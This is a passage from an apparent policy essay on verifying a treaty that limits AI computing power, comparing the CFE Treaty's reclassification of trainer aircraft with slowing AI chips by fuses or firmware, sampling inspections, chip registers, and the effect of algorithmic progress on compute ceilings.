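Physical removal is closest to what the trainer protocol required, but a chip's arithmetic units are microscopic and built into the same silicon as circuits it still needs, so nobody can take them out like a gunsight. Removing the links between chips is easier, and Scher and colleagues suggest that chips joined by slow cables could run models but not train them with the methods of 2025. Inspectors can see the cables, but an owner can replace one in minutes, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips whose links Nvidia had slowed.

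Firmware limits have a poor record even against private users. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping miners would leave the cards to gamers. The company said the limit relied on a secure connection between the chip, its firmware and the driver software. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one model. By mid-2022 independent programmers had found a way around the limit on most of the affected cards.

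A government would have far more resources than those programmers. Scher and colleagues doubt that firmware for tracking chips would hold up against a state, and note that owners could decline to install it. The same objections apply to firmware that slows chips. Baker and colleagues write that security features built into chips still have unsolved technical problems, and that states may have to replace insecure chips. For existing chips, they see more promise in separate monitoring devices, such as taps on the network cables.

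Rearming is also harder to prevent when the missing part is software. The MIRI draft bans salvaging or reselling components from decommissioned chips without permission, which is stricter than the CFE rule that let owners keep their gunsights and pylons. But an owner can copy a firmware file and hide it anywhere, and a single copy could restore every chip of that model.

Permanent fuses are the best of the three methods for limiting arithmetic speed, but manufacturers normally set them before sale, and the safest list of eligible chips would contain only designs no longer in production. The parties would therefore have to choose between reclassifying old chips by weaker methods and admitting new chips with fuses. Admitting a limited number of new chips with fuses seems less risky, provided they count towards the cap. A firmware limit alone should not qualify a chip for reclassification.

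### The file, the certificate and the objection

A technical file for chips, like the one for trainer aircraft, could contain a diagram of the circuits, a list of those disabled, and magnified images of the fuses before and after the change. It should also include test programs and the results expected from full-speed and slowed chips. Other states could then compare a chip with the file.

The Soviet air force could get the drawings of its own aircraft, but a Chinese company that owns H100s does not have Nvidia's designs. Nvidia would have to prepare the file, and the US government would have to allow it. The file would also reveal secrets far more valuable than the wiring of a MiG-21. China might doubt that an American manufacturer had described every circuit honestly. Baker and colleagues list a related task, checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its design, as an open research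 problem.

The inspectors would identify chips by serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are in a data centre, and counting the chips to make sure none is missing. Under the MIRI draft, states would register the location, type and serial number of the chips in every group above the limit, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of transfers and wait for approval.

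A register that lists each chip's serial number would be better than the CFE's annual reports, which left serial numbers out. Exempt chips would have to stay on the register even when held in small groups, or they could go unreported, like unarmed trainers at a flying school without combat aircraft. An identifier stored inside the chip is harder to forge than a printed serial number, which is easy to copy, though an inspector would need trusted equipment to read it.

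A single state could keep a trainer in the count by declaring an ambiguity within 30 days. The same rule for chips would probably lead to more objections, because the United States and China would have strong commercial reasons to delay each other. The MIRI draft has a similar problem, because its governing council would start with those two countries, act by consensus and let either veto the technical body's decisions.

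Speed tests could make objections easier to settle than they are for trainer aircraft, whose lack of weapons can't be measured this way. The procedure could require the objecting state to name the serial numbers it doubted and the limit it believed those chips had exceeded, and could give the owner the right to a second test within, say, ten days. If the chips passed with both sides' engineers present, the objection would lapse. A retest would not show whether the owner could later restore the chips, so the parties would have to settle that question when they approved the file.

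### Checking a sample

An inspection team of nine could look inside every aircraft in a batch of 20. It could not test 100,000 chips one by one, but it could test a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips has been secretly restored and inspectors test *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one restored chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent restored and 300 chips tested, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

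The table gives the results for a stock of 100,000 slowed chips.

| Chips secretly restored | Share of the stock | Chance of finding at least one by testing 300 | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 17 | 0.017% | 5% | About 16,000 |

The size of the stock hardly affects how many chips need to be tested. Testing 300 chips out of a million gives almost the same chance of catching a 1 per cent violation as testing 300 out of 100,000. A sample would probably miss 17 restored H100s, just enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored group. It would be much more likely to find a violation large enough to affect the balance between states.

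The owner would gain fairly little by restoring even 1,000 chips. If all 100,000 had been cut to 20 per cent of their speed, restoring 1,000 would raise their combined speed by 4 per cent. To gain 40 per cent, the owner would have to restore 10,000, and inspectors would almost certainly find at least one of them.

These figures assume that the inspectors choose the chips themselves from a complete list and that the test never misses a restored chip. If it missed half of them, the 95 per cent chance would fall to 78 per cent. The owner must also be unable to swap the chosen chips or slow them again before the test. Firmware limits have another weakness here, because an owner might reinstate one across a whole data centre while the inspectors were travelling to the site, which isn't possible with a fuse or a missing part.

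Electricity meters could help detect restored chips between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the power a data centre draws with the amount its declared chips should need. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 1,000 restored chips could add at most 0.7 megawatts. That would be hard to notice at a site drawing tens of megawatts, but restoring all 100,000 chips would probably be noticeable.

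Inspectors also need access to the chips. The MIRI draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared facilities, but a challenge inspection anywhere else would need the council's consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as a CFE state could refuse a challenge inspection.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, since inspectors can only sample chips that are on the list. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A state with a hidden stock of that size would have little reason to risk restoring chips inspectors already knew about.

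### Why slowed chips should still count

Slowed chips, unlike disarmed trainers, still add up. If 100,000 chips run at 20 per cent of their original speed, and the work divides well between them, together they equal 20,000 full-speed chips:

100,000 × 0.20 = 20,000

If coordinating so many chips wasted 30 per cent of their capacity, they would still equal 14,000 H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed and efficiency, 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. An exemption that ignored such chips would let a state build a supercomputer outside the limits without breaking the rules.

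The simplest solution is to count each slowed chip at its remaining speed. The 100,000 chips would then use up 20,000 H100-equivalents of the state's allowance instead of 100,000, leaving 80,000 for other uses. The US rule on remote access to data centres already adds up the performance of all the chips involved similarly.

A treaty would still need to cap the number of slowed chips even if it counted them in proportion to their speed. Suppose a state has a ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents and owns 100,000 H100s. It slows all of them, buys 80,000 more at full speed and then secretly restores the old ones. It now has 180,000, or 80 per cent more than its ceiling. If it could slow only 11,000 chips, the same steps would put it less than 9 per cent over.

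Arithmetic speed is also an incomplete measure, as Nvidia's H20 showed. An agreement meant to limit both the training and use of AI would have to count memory too. Owners would then gain much less by slowing only the arithmetic, and some might prefer to scrap their chips.

Scher and colleagues would also let the council limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, so that no state could stockpile chips and then withdraw from the agreement. This limit would be easier to check than a limit on slowed chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced processors and memory.

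### When algorithms improve

Unlike a MiG-21U certified in 1995, which was no more dangerous ten years later, a slowed chip can become more capable without anyone modifying it, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study, assume that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year.

More recent work suggests faster progress, with efficiency rising about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reached this estimate by combining 1,324 test results from 179 models into a single scale of ability, so that models could be compared even if they had never been given the same tests.

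Better algorithms would make up for a chip's loss of 80 per cent of its speed in about 18 months at the slower rate, or about 11 months at the faster rate. The slowed chip could then do as much useful training in a day as a full-speed chip could when the parties certified it.

How much algorithmic progress matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. The CFE Treaty was meant to keep a balance between two alliances. If rival states have the same algorithms, progress helps them equally, and a slowed chip is still only a fifth as fast as a full-speed one. But the MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so what a chip can do matters more than how it compares with a rival's.

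Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The 100,000 slowed chips, equivalent to 20,000 full-speed ones, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Limiting computing power would still have some effect, since Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

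Periodic review is the usual answer to changing technology. The MIRI draft schedules a conference every three years, but in that time a fixed number of operations would come to do the work of 27 times as many at the slower rate of progress and 216 times as many at the faster one. To deal with this problem, the draft includes a quicker procedure. The technical body would test models trained within the limits, and in urgent cases its director could tighten a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

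Even a quick review might come too late after a sudden advance. The 2024 study estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, had cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. A review might also not cover chips that were already exempt. Certification under the trainer protocol had no expiry date, which would not suit chips as it did old aircraft. A chip's certificate could last one or two years, after which the chip would count in full again unless it met the current limits. Owners would dislike the uncertainty, but they would know about it before deciding to slow a chip.

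States could also set limits on models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using pretraining loss, which does not reflect the later stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. An unexpected improvement in pretraining loss could prompt a review of the chip limits, though it could not show which chips to exempt.

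Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into more efficient training. They admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but argue that ordinary consumer computers would otherwise become powerful enough to be dangerous. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check whether researchers complied. This would be much harder than testing chips, and a small group could do important work in secret.

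A ceiling on total computing power would prevent states from getting around the limits with large numbers of slow chips, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved unless the parties kept lowering it. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 37,000 within three years to have the same effect on training. States would be very unlikely to accept cuts that large, so a realistic ceiling would delay dangerous systems but not prevent them.
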